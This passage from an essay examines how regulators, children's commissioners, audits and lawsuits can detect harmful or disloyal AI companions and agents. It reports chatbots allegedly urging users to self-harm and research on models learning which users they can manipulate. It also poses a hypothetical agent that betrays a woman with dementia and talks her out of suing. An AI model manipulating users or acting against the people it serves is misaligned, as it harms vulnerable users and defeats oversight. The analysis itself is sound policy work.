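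The Irish ombudsman couldn't investigate a private AI company. In October 2026, during the lower-house debate on a new online safety law, Australia's government rejected an amendment that would have had the telecommunications ombudsman do this for users, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026).

### England: a campaign without compelled evidence

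In April 2025 de Souza published a report on nudification apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude image. Girls told her office they had stopped posting pictures of themselves because of these apps. She called for a complete ban on the apps and for legal duties on companies that develop generative AI.

The commissioner's office couldn't compel the companies to provide anything, so it relied on children's accounts and on examining the tools, which anyone could find online. That was enough in this case, because a nudification app has no defensible use on a photograph of a child and the harm is clear without internal documents. In December 2025 the government announced that it would ban such tools. Women's organisations and MPs had also wanted a ban, so we can't say how much the commissioner contributed to the decision.

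The same approach would be much weaker against a companion that harms children slowly. Children can describe what the companion said to them, but they can't see whether the company trained it to keep them talking.

### Australia: eSafety questions four companies

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected children from July to September 2025. The questions covered age checks, staffing, training data, and the filters on user messages and model replies. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a company that refused to answer could face daily fines. eSafety published the companies' answers in March 2026.

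In their answers, the four companies admitted that none of them had robust age checks. Chub AI and Nomi also admitted that they had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and Nomi had only seven employees in total. Chub AI did not check its models' outputs for sexual or self-harm material, and relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce it. Before Chub AI left Australia, it told users there who searched for some companions that the law restricted this content, and added "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location).

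Three of the companies also trained their models on users' past conversations, both individually and in bulk. eSafety's main concern about this is that harmful material will get into the training data. For loyalty, the greater danger may be that a model learns which users it can manipulate, as Williams and colleagues demonstrated with simulated users.

eSafety asked how often each safety tool made mistakes, and none of the companies gave a proper error rate. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi had once recorded them for some tools but had stopped. Chai answered "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said that its methods did not produce such a number, though it measured performance in other ways. A company that doesn't know how often its self-harm filter fails can't tell a regulator whether the filter protects children.

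The companies also reported how many user complaints they had confirmed as breaches of their own rules. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 complaints about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Chub AI's rules didn't mention self-harm, so no complaint about it could count as a breach. Character.AI looks worst on this measure, but it had far more users and 37 safety staff to confirm complaints. A provider with no rules and nobody to read complaints would report no confirmed breaches, however harmful its service was.

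### Answers that nobody tested

eSafety did no technical tests to check what the companies told it. One contradiction shows the cost of this. The report lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. Later it records Chai's statement that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". Perhaps the two passages use different definitions of help. A tester could have settled the matter by talking to the app. If Chai's app failed to offer help even half the time, five test conversations would have had a 97% chance of revealing at least one failure.

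Admissions are strong evidence because a company has little reason to invent them, but reassuring answers are weaker. Suppose that every company with a working filter claims to have one, and so do 80% of companies without one (an invented figure). The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and the regulator learns very little from it. A penalty for lying deters only companies that expect someone to check. If it cuts the 80% to 30%, the ratio falls to 0.3, and the claim becomes about as informative as a moderately good audit.

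Australia's regulator, eSafety, has since run its own tests of Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, and found that adult strangers could contact children, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox makes enforceable promise to address remaining online safety concerns*. Roblox then made a court-enforceable promise to block such contact unless a parent consents, and to pay an independent auditor to assess its safety measures. This is the first such audit that eSafety has required under the Online Safety Act. Roblox isn't an AI companion, but a regulator could use the same combination of testing, binding promises and an outside audit on one.

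### Did the notices change anything?

eSafety describes the changes that companies made after it questioned them as positive developments. The dates make it harder to credit the notices:

| Company | Change for Australian children | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Removed chat for under-18s and added age checks by early 2026 | It announced a worldwide end to open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025, while facing lawsuits in the US |
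| Chai | Ended free access on 8 March 2026 | New Australian codes took effect on 9 March |
| Chub AI | Blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025 | The notice is dated 16 October |
| Nomi | Promised more age checks | None needed, since this was only a promise |

Chub AI may have left because of earlier contact with the regulator, and questions from several governments probably influenced Character.AI. The codes seem a more likely explanation for Chai. They require companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit material from children, either by not generating it or by checking ages, and a company that defies a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The notices probably helped by showing the regulator where to enforce the codes.

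Some of the changes also protect children less than they seem to. Chai's subscription will keep out many children who have no bank card, but it doesn't make the companion safer for those who get in. A child can get around Chub AI's block by following the company's own advice to use a VPN.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

The FTC began a similar inquiry in September 2025 under its 6(b) power, which lets it order companies to provide information for a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The FTC (2025) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, so it reached much larger companies than eSafety did. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* lists some of the information the agency wanted: users' ages, how long they spent with companions, how common sexual exchanges with minors were, and how companies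 tested for harm.

The agency also asked how companies made money from users' engagement. That practice comes closer to betrayal than anything in eSafety's published findings because a provider can profit from a child's attachment, as with the AI toys.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study by late November 2026. Its similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024. At that pace, the FTC would publish its findings on companions in mid-2029, when a child who was ten at the start would be nearly fourteen and the products would be very different. The orders may already have made companies more careful, but Meta and OpenAI had announced new restrictions the week before the orders were sent, so those restrictions can't be a response to receiving them.

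In September 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the agency has not said whether it has found any violations. Unlike the study, the investigation can lead to enforcement, but it covers much more than risks to children.

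### Laws that require testing, reports or audits

California has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Its first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, passed in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the 2025 law requires platforms to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them. These are mostly rules about the product, and a company could follow them badly without anyone outside it noticing.

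Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed that law. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that the bill would have banned companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. A proposed ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), later called for independent audits whose reports would go to the state.

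The legislature adopted the idea of audits in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* says that operators must assess risks every year, pay for independent child safety audits, and notify parents when a child turns off safety settings. Here is how the main laws stood in late November 2026:

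| Law | What it adds for a verifier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yearly reports to the state on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Risk assessments and independent child safety audits | Signed; under the state's usual rule, takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 867 | None, but bans chatbot toys for under-16s for four years | Signed |
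| Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes | Duties that eSafety can enforce with penalties | Mostly in force since March 2026 |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Yearly risk assessments and notice of risky changes | Passed on 25 November 2026; takes effect 12 months later |

In China, too, new rules forced ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba to put their companion chatbots through an evaluation before offering them to the public again, TechRadar reports.

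The Australian Act will replace both the codes and the expectations behind the 2025 notices with a single duty of care. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, puts the maximum fine at 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. Companies will have to warn eSafety before they introduce significant changes that could create new risks. These warnings would be particularly useful for AI companions, because a new model can change every child's companion overnight. But the opposition leader has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*.

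In California's audits, the operator hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. Two other laws that Newsom signed that week create standards and a public registry for AI auditors. According to Mondaq, registered auditors must be financially independent of the businesses they audit. That should stop a company from using its own subsidiary, but auditors will still want to be rehired. Having a state office assign auditors by lot would remove that incentive.

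The public may also see little of what the auditors find. One version of SB 1119 provided for a yearly report from California's attorney general with only a high-level summary of each audit, though qualified researchers could have used anonymised data. The Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the yearly report to be a major cost (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). If the state doesn't fund the report, the audits could be filed away, as Winterbourne View's incident records were.

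The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) called an earlier version of SB 1119 an important step but opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Ambrose (2026) raises a broader objection in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, and she worries that a patchwork of rules would burden companies without protecting children. She prefers transparency, safeguards against documented harms, and better parental controls. Her worry about a patchwork is reasonable, since fifty different audits would probably waste money that could pay for a single good audit. Parental controls are a weaker answer, because they depend on a parent who knows about the companion and has time to supervise it.

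Safeguards also have to work. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, but its new version of ChatGPT for teenagers didn't consistently alert parents with linked accounts to conversations about self-harm when Common Sense Media tested it, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI said that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links the accounts, and that a technical fault may have delayed some.

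### How independent are these offices?

A government can weaken a children's office without abolishing it, by choosing a friendly commissioner or underfunding the office. England's education secretary appoints the commissioner and the education department funds the office, even though the commissioner's job includes criticising that department's policies. In 2009 a committee of MPs declined to endorse the minister's choice, Maggie Atkinson, because it doubted that she would be independent enough, but he appointed her anyway. Ireland's children's ombudsman is formally more independent, because the president makes the appointment after both houses of parliament pass a resolution, but the office's money still comes through the government.

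Atkinson's office was less compliant than the MPs had feared. In November 2012 her deputy, Sue Berelowitz, reported that at least 16,500 children in England were at risk of sexual exploitation in a single year. An unnamed government source dismissed the report to journalists as "hysterical" and "half-baked". Two years later, an inquiry led by Alexis Jay estimated that men had sexually exploited about 1,400 children in Rotherham alone over 16 years. The problem was plainly real, though Jay's estimate doesn't prove that Berelowitz's number was right. The government kept the office, and Parliament gave it stronger powers in 2014, so ministers' contempt did it no lasting damage in this case.

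The FTC is more exposed to political pressure. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, and he later ordered the agency to address the legality of state AI laws. In a proposed policy statement, the agency suggested that companies that alter their chatbots' answers to comply with state law might be deceiving customers, according to SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias*. Its chairman said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. The agency could still investigate companions honestly, but parents would have reason to worry about how it would handle a finding that embarrassed the industry.

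Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has stayed in office for ten years despite hostility from technology companies and American officials. Her main weakness now may be technical. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 she said regulators need the skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems themselves, because companies' policies and assurances don't show whether safeguards work. Traditional children's offices are further behind, since they employ mostly lawyers, caseworkers and policy researchers. They would have to hire outsiders to examine a model's weights, but they could afford to test a companion's behaviour by posing as children, as charities already do.

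### A strong commissioner or a specialised regulator

The best argument for a strong commissioner is that the AI systems affecting one child can fall under different regulators. The same child may have an AI tutor at school, a companion on his phone and a social worker who uses AI to write up her visits. A commissioner can examine whether all three serve him. A regulator tends to look for the harms in its statute, which is why eSafety's findings focus on explicit material and contain little about attachment. A commissioner also doesn't need to maintain a working relationship with the companies, and can criticise the regulator when it is slow.

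Events in 2025 and 2026 support the case for the regulator. Regulators could question companies that England's commissioner could only criticise, and Chai changed its service the day before enforceable rules took effect. Checking a filter or a set of training data also requires engineers, whom a small office would struggle to recruit and keep. Two offices with overlapping duties might each leave the other to act on a warning, as the council and the CQC did with the charge nurse's email.

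The regulator should probably have the power to test models and fine companies, since a commissioner with a few dozen staff would use it badly. But the commissioner could have the right to demand a particular test, see the full results and publish them. The regulator would then have to answer each request by a deadline, so neither office could assume that the other was dealing with the problem. For instance, a commissioner could have asked eSafety to test whether Chai's app offered help to a child who mentioned self-harm.

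The woman with dementia has less protection than the child. Wales has had a commissioner for older people since 2008, but England has none. California's new audit duty concerns children, so the provider of her agent could meet it without anyone examining how the agent treats her. If the agent betrays her, someone may have to take the provider to court on her behalf.

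## Next friends and attorneys general: suing on behalf of those who cannot

In a lawsuit, a court can order the provider to hand over its records, including the agent's instructions and its contracts with home-care firms. But the court will hear the case only if the person suing has **standing**, the right to bring that particular case. In American federal courts, that person must show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can probably put right. The woman with dementia has such an injury because she lost her physiotherapy, but she can't hire a lawyer or tell that she needs one. A neighbour who notices that she has stopped walking has no injury of her own.

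The law has two main ways around this. A **next friend** is a person who sues on behalf of someone who can't. The woman would remain the real plaintiff, and any compensation would be hers. **Parens patriae** (Latin for "parent of the country") is the state's authority to protect people who can't protect themselves. American attorneys general can sue on this basis, but the Supreme Court held in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982) that the state needs an interest beyond those of particular individuals. One cancelled course of physiotherapy wouldn't meet that requirement, though thousands might.

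### Whitmore v. Arkansas

The leading American case on next friends concerned a man who wanted nobody to sue for him. Ronald Simmons murdered 16 people in Arkansas, received death sentences and refused to appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, tried to appeal for him. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the attempt by seven votes to two. It described two conditions that earlier courts had set for a next friend:

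- She must explain why the person can't go to court himself, for example because of mental incompetence.
- She must be truly dedicated to his best interests.

Some judges had also suggested that a next friend needs a significant relationship with the person she represents, but the Court did not make clear whether this is required. The conditions exist to keep out "intruders or uninvited meddlers". Whitmore failed the first condition because a state court had held a hearing and found Simmons competent to refuse.

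Whitmore also had his own reason to sue. Arkansas judges compared death sentences with one another, and he argued that leaving out Simmons's crimes would skew the comparison in his case. The Court found this harm too speculative to count as an injury, but his motive shows why judges ask whose interests a next friend is serving.

Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in dissent that Arkansas's highest court had reversed 8 of the 19 death-penalty cases it had reviewed since 1983. If a prisoner can waive his appeal and nobody else can bring it, some wrongful sentences will go undiscovered. That may be acceptable out of respect for a competent person's decision, but it is harder to accept if the party under suspicion influenced the decision. For example, an AI agent could tell a woman with early dementia that a lawsuit would upset her family, and a court might then find her competent and respect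 her refusal to sue.

### Foster children in Rhode Island

In 2007 Rhode Island's Child Advocate, an official who protects the rights of children in state care, brought a suit alleging that the state's foster-care system neglected and abused children. Three adults agreed to sue on the children's behalf as next friends. Mary Melvin had fostered one boy for two years but hadn't seen him since about 1998. Kathleen Collins had been another boy's school psychologist. Gregory Elliott, a sociologist who studied child maltreatment, had never met the four boys he was to represent.

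The trial judge dismissed the case because the adults lacked a significant relationship with the children, who already had guardians appointed by the family court. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Sam and Tony M. v. Carcieri* (2010) and accepted all three adults, including Elliott. It reasoned that foster children often have no lasting ties to any adult, and that these children were suing their own legal guardian, the state. It said courts should instead ask whether a next friend knows the case, why she is pursuing it and whether she can do it well. The family court's guardians had no authority outside that court, and the lawyers among them had about 400 cases each.

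According to the Child Advocate, the people closest to the children had conflicts of interest or feared retaliation from the agency, and declined to take part. If she was right, a strict relationship test would have limited the choice of next friend to the people least free to sue.

Other courts are stricter. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, would accept a stranger only in "desperate circumstances". In North Carolina, a federal judge dismissed a foster-care suit because the next friends had no significant relationship with the children. The National Association of Counsel for Children (2026), which supports the children's appeal, calls this a catch-22. The plaintiffs allege that a quarter of the state's hardest-to-place children have moved at least fifty times, which leaves few adults who know them well enough to sue on their behalf. The children in *Bryan C. v. Lambrew*, a case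 in Maine's federal district court, avoided this problem because their state-appointed guardians sued as next friends.

A next friend may also need a lawyer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit stopped a daughter from suing for her mother because she didn't have one. Each of these conditions keeps out some meddlers, but it can also keep out people who would be useful verifiers:

| Condition | Meddler it keeps out | Useful verifier it may keep out |
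|---|---|---|
| The woman can't sue for herself | A niece who disagrees with her competent aunt | A neighbour who sees that the agent talked a competent but trusting woman out of suing |
| The next friend is dedicated to her interests | A home-care firm that wants her business | A charity that would help her but mainly wants to change how the provider treats everyone |
| They have a significant relationship (some courts) | A stranger looking for a test case | An auditor who found the betrayal in the agent's logs but has never met her |
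| The next friend has a lawyer | Someone with a hopeless case | A daughter who can't afford one |

The woman's son is another obstacle if he is her legal guardian and opposes the suit, because a federal court will usually defer to him unless his interests conflict with hers. A neighbour could try to prove a conflict by showing that the son told the agent to save money for his inheritance. But the neighbour would need his instructions to the agent, and could probably get them only through the suit.

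Winning the right to sue didn't help the Rhode Island children quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Sam M. v. Chafee*, a summary of the case, records that only two of the original ten plaintiffs remained by February 2012, because the others had been adopted or grown up. The trial court then barred the children's lawyers from gathering evidence about the agency's general policies and from meeting the children before the trial. It ruled for the state in 2014, largely because the children lacked the evidence it had stopped them from seeking. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2015. The parties settled in 2018, by which time a child who was eight when the suit began was an adult. The state accepted strict rules on group homes and regular reports from outside monitors.

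### The families who sued Character.AI

Standing was less of a problem in the suits against Character.AI because parents brought the first ones. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued that October for herself and as the representative of his estate. Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* reports that she had watched him decline over ten months. She learned how attached he was to the chatbots only after his death, so even an attentive parent had missed the cause.

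The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbots' words. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The case could then move to discovery, in which the parties demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. Very little of what discovery produced has become public. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she hadn't been allowed to see her son's last messages, because the company called them confidential trade secrets. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed Character.AI's technology, settled with her in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. They did not publish the terms.

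Two Texas families sued in December 2024 on behalf of living children, a 17-year-old boy with autism and an 11-year-old girl. The boy's mother had found the conversations on his phone. She told the same subcommittee that the company had tried to hold her son to an **arbitration clause**, a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with less discovery and no public hearing. She said the company claimed he had accepted the clause at 15, and that it also tried to limit its liability to $100. She also said it made him answer questions under oath while he was in a psychiatric institution, against the advice of the staff treating him. By her account, the public learned almost nothing about the company from this process.

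In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in Texas, Florida, Colorado and New York, among others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The settlements may well have been right for them, and a family that has lost a child doesn't owe the public a trial. But no court decided whether the chatbots were defective, and parents of other users can't read what the lawyers found.

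### The states follow

The arbitration clauses in a company's user contracts don't bind a state attorney general who sues the company, because the attorney general is not a party to those contracts. But the states did not discover the problem themselves. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* reports that state investigations began after Garcia's suit. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation within days of the Texas families' suit, according to Futurism's *Texas Attorney General Investigating Google-Backed AI Startup*.

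Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and data laws. He sued on behalf of the state rather than as a child's next friend, so he didn't need a family to come forward. WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that he sought $2,000 per count and a court order against deceptive practices. In reply, the company pointed to its ban on open-ended chats for users under 18.

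Coleman released the full complaint only in October, after many of its specific allegations had been blacked out for nine months. It quotes chatbots that advised users to starve or cut themselves. The Straits Times notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear, so the quotes don't show how often a child would get such advice. An email from March 2025 is more revealing. In it, a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had urged them to kill themselves. That user did complain, but nobody outside the company could have known about it.

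Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says they allege breaches of consumer law and a public nuisance, and that Florida filed the first such state suit in June. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* adds that some allegations may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August. These cases are too new to have produced much evidence.

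### Bankruptcy and the evidence

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy generally halts private suits against a company, though states can keep enforcing their laws. Character.AI hopes to resolve the states' claims and the private ones together, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was negotiating with the states and had reached preliminary settlements with five families.

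Character.AI also planned to sell its users' conversations, including those from 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, and 42 attorneys general objected. They say the company gave bidders information about its safety failures that it didn't share with the court, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. If so, bidders could learn more about the risks of its product than the parents whose children used it.

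On 2 December, the company said that the winning bidder would not get the accounts or data of users under 18 (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). This is better for the children's privacy, but if the company deletes the children's chats, it will also destroy the best record of what its chatbots said to them. An independent body could keep a sealed copy for the courts. On 3 December, the attorneys general and a watchdog evaluating the deals' effect on consumers' privacy asked the judge to postpone the sale hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

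### How often a suit would expose a disloyal agent

Discovery can reveal decisions that no beneficiary could see. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and obtained internal emails about its AI companions. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Meta's safety staff had objected to companions capable of romantic and sexual exchanges, and that the state accuses Mark Zuckerberg of rejecting their advice on protecting minors. Meta says the state picked the documents selectively. A child talking to one of these companions could not have known about this internal dispute, and a tester posing as a child could have found the behaviour but not who approved it.

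The weakness is that somebody has to notice the harm first. Suppose that an agent serving 50,000 households betrays 2,000 of them, that 1% of the betrayed families notice, that a tenth of those can and do sue, and that half of the suits reach discovery and make the findings public. (These figures are invented.) Each betrayal then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the agent, and the chance that at least one does so is

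1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5)^2000 ≈ 63%.

If arbitration clauses and secret settlements cut the share of suits that make findings public from a half to a tenth, the chance falls to 18%. A disloyal provider could protect itself quite cheaply by settling with the few families who notice. But a single family's suit can still be very valuable, because all 50,000 households use the same agent and the suit could expose an instruction that affects them all.

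The woman with dementia would be an unlikely plaintiff. A court can connect a child's death with a chat log, but weak legs at 84 have many possible causes, and the damages for a few months of lost physiotherapy would be too small to interest most lawyers. Her son may also have accepted an arbitration clause when he opened the account. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), which involved nursing-home residents whose relatives had signed such clauses under powers of attorney, the Supreme Court held that Kentucky's courts could not require a power of attorney to mention arbitration expressly before a relative could use it to sign one.

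Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies required them to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. An attorney general could demand the same of an AI company, with users' names and conversations removed. A grieving family has much less power to insist on this, and the company may offer them more money to stay silent.

### Plaintiffs not yet born

In the Philippines, the lawyer Antonio Oposa organised a suit by a group of children, including his own, to cancel the country's logging licences. The children said they were suing for their own generation and for those not yet born. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that they could, relying on a constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology and on each generation's responsibility to the next. It also held that the children had a case worth trying.

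The court did not cancel any licences. It sent the case back for trial, where the children could add the logging companies as defendants, but they did not pursue it. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the case a Pyrrhic victory in 2003. Living children could have sued over the forests for themselves, so the ruling on future generations made little practical difference. The children's fitness to represent those generations was also never checked. Future Filipinos would probably prefer the forests to whatever the logging income would pay for, but nobody argued the case for logging on their behalf.

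*Juliana v. United States* went further in some ways but failed. In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels, and the climate scientist James Hansen joined as guardian for future generations. In 2020, a federal appeals court accepted that some of the young people had concrete injuries (one had repeatedly had to leave his home because of flooding) and that federal policy might have contributed. But it dismissed the case by two votes to one because it thought judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan to cut emissions. The court ended a revised version of the case in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025.

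One injured plaintiff is enough for standing, so the appeals court never had to decide whether Hansen could represent the unborn. He would have struggled under *Whitmore*. People not yet born can't sue for themselves, but nobody can have a significant relationship with them, and the Supreme Court has said that a future injury must be "certainly impending". *Juliana* still had some value as a means of detection, because the judges who dismissed it found substantial evidence that the government had long promoted fossil fuels despite knowing that they could cause catastrophic climate change.

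### Should strangers be able to sue?

The main argument for wider standing is that people who detect a betrayal are often not allowed to sue over it. An auditor may find it in the logs, or a pharmacist may notice missed prescriptions, but neither can sue because neither has lost anything. Judges may also set the conditions for standing too strictly, because they see the harm done by meddlers who appear before them but not the harm done by excluding a good verifier whose evidence nobody hears.

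American law already lets uninjured people sue in one area. Under the False Claims Act, a nurse who knows that a nursing home bills Medicare for therapy it never gave can sue on the government's behalf and keep typically 15% to 30% of the money recovered. She needs no relationship with any patient. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that this arrangement is unconstitutional, though other courts have upheld it. The Act also covers only fraud against the government, so it wouldn't help if the son pays for the agent himself.

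One objection is that several people may claim to represent the same beneficiary. A son might want his mother's physiotherapy restored, his sister might think the sessions frightened their mother, and a charity might want to use her case against the whole industry. Whoever files first could settle on bad terms and prevent the others from suing. A judge can choose between them, but would have to work out what is best for the mother, which is what a next friend is supposed to help the judge do.

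She might also not have wanted the suit. A private woman could have hated having lawyers read her medical letters, and the Texas boy's experience shows that a suit can be hard on the person it is meant to help. Her earlier wishes should count heavily, but neither the agent nor the son should be the only source for them.

Strategic litigation, which uses a chosen case to try to change a whole system, can also lead lawyers away from their clients' interests. Children's Rights' *Huge Victory for Rhode Island Foster Kids* presents the 2010 ruling as a step toward "sweeping child welfare reforms", a worthwhile goal that one boy's suit could not have achieved. But most of the original children had left care long before the reforms came, and some might have been better off with a quick settlement that found them a home.

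These objections are strongest when a stranger wants money or control over the beneficiary's care, and much weaker when he wants only to see the agent's instructions and commercial contracts, which contain little about her. A court could therefore let an uninjured verifier with some evidence of betrayal sue for those documents alone. If he sought anything more, the court could apply the stricter conditions and appoint a separate lawyer for the beneficiary, who would be free to oppose the next friend.

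## A second advocate: adversarial and inquisitorial hearings, and debate between AI systems

A lawyer who is free to oppose the next friend is a second advocate, meaning an independent representative of the beneficiary who checks or opposes the first one. If one representative betrays the woman with dementia, the other can tell the court even if she notices nothing. But the second advocate needs access to the evidence and a reason to look for it, and legal systems differ in who looks for it.

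### Where should the man live?

Suppose a 70-year-old man has had a severe stroke and can no longer decide where to live. The council wants to move him from hospital to a care home. His sister wants him back in his flat, with carers visiting four times a day. He keeps saying he wants to go home, though sometimes he means the house he grew up in.

In an **adversarial** hearing, opposing parties find and present the evidence. The council's lawyer presents a report on the man's falls. The sister's lawyer calls a neighbour as a witness, presents a price quote from a home-care firm, and asks the report's author whether the man fell because the ward had mislaid his walking frame. The judge mostly listens, then decides based on the two sides' evidence.

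In an **inquisitorial** hearing, the judge directs the inquiry. She might order the hospital's records, send an occupational therapist to watch the man make tea in his own kitchen, and visit him herself. The lawyers can suggest questions, but she decides which ones to pursue.

An adversarial hearing requires more of the man than an inquisitorial one. A party has to instruct a lawyer, choose which points to fight, and notice when a witness gets something wrong. He can't do this, so a next friend has to do it for him. Without one, only the council and the sister would be heard, and both might prefer the care home (she may be hoping to sell the flat), which would leave nobody to make the case for going home. An inquisitorial hearing can proceed without his instructions, but the judge needs time to find out about him, and he can't tell the judge what she has overlooked.

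Few courts are purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial. England's Court of Protection, which decides cases like this man's, takes evidence from the parties but can also order its own reports. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) think it is a mistake to attribute the difference between continental and American courts to an inquisitorial method of gathering facts. They put more weight on what the parties do before the trial, how discovery works, how involved the judge is, and how the court examines witnesses.

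### Experiments with hidden facts

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on the two procedures in the 1970s. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in an invented case about a man who stabbed a friend during a fight. The students used points to obtain facts, and each new fact required more points than the last. Half of them were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning for a client. The rest had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers set the share of each student's facts that favoured his side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

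Partisans did not search harder in general. They did so only when the evidence was against them, buying about 26 facts on average when 25% were favourable, compared with about 20 for neutral students. The number of different facts that reached the judge was also much the same under every arrangement, at 18 to 20. What changed was the mixture:

| Facts found that favour side A | Shown by two neutral lawyers | Shown by two partisans | Shown by a partisan for A and a neutral lawyer |
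|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 64% | 88% |

When the initial evidence favored one side, using two partisan advocates made the evidence more balanced, because the one with the weaker case kept searching for more. This helps when the initial evidence is misleading, as it would be if the agent had written most of it, but when the initial evidence is accurate, the extra searching makes a weak case look stronger than it is.

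The last column is worrying for people who can't speak for themselves. If the provider has a committed lawyer and the beneficiary has only a neutral official, the judge sees evidence tilted about ten points toward the provider. A visitor who reports both sides is therefore a poor substitute for someone whose job is to argue the beneficiary's case.

Thibaut and Walker also tested whether procedure can offset a judge's prejudice. According to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of their book *Procedural Justice*, half of the subjects first read cases that led them to expect guilt. All the subjects then heard 50 facts, 25 on each side. The expectation affected verdicts less when two opposed presenters split the facts than when one person presented them all.

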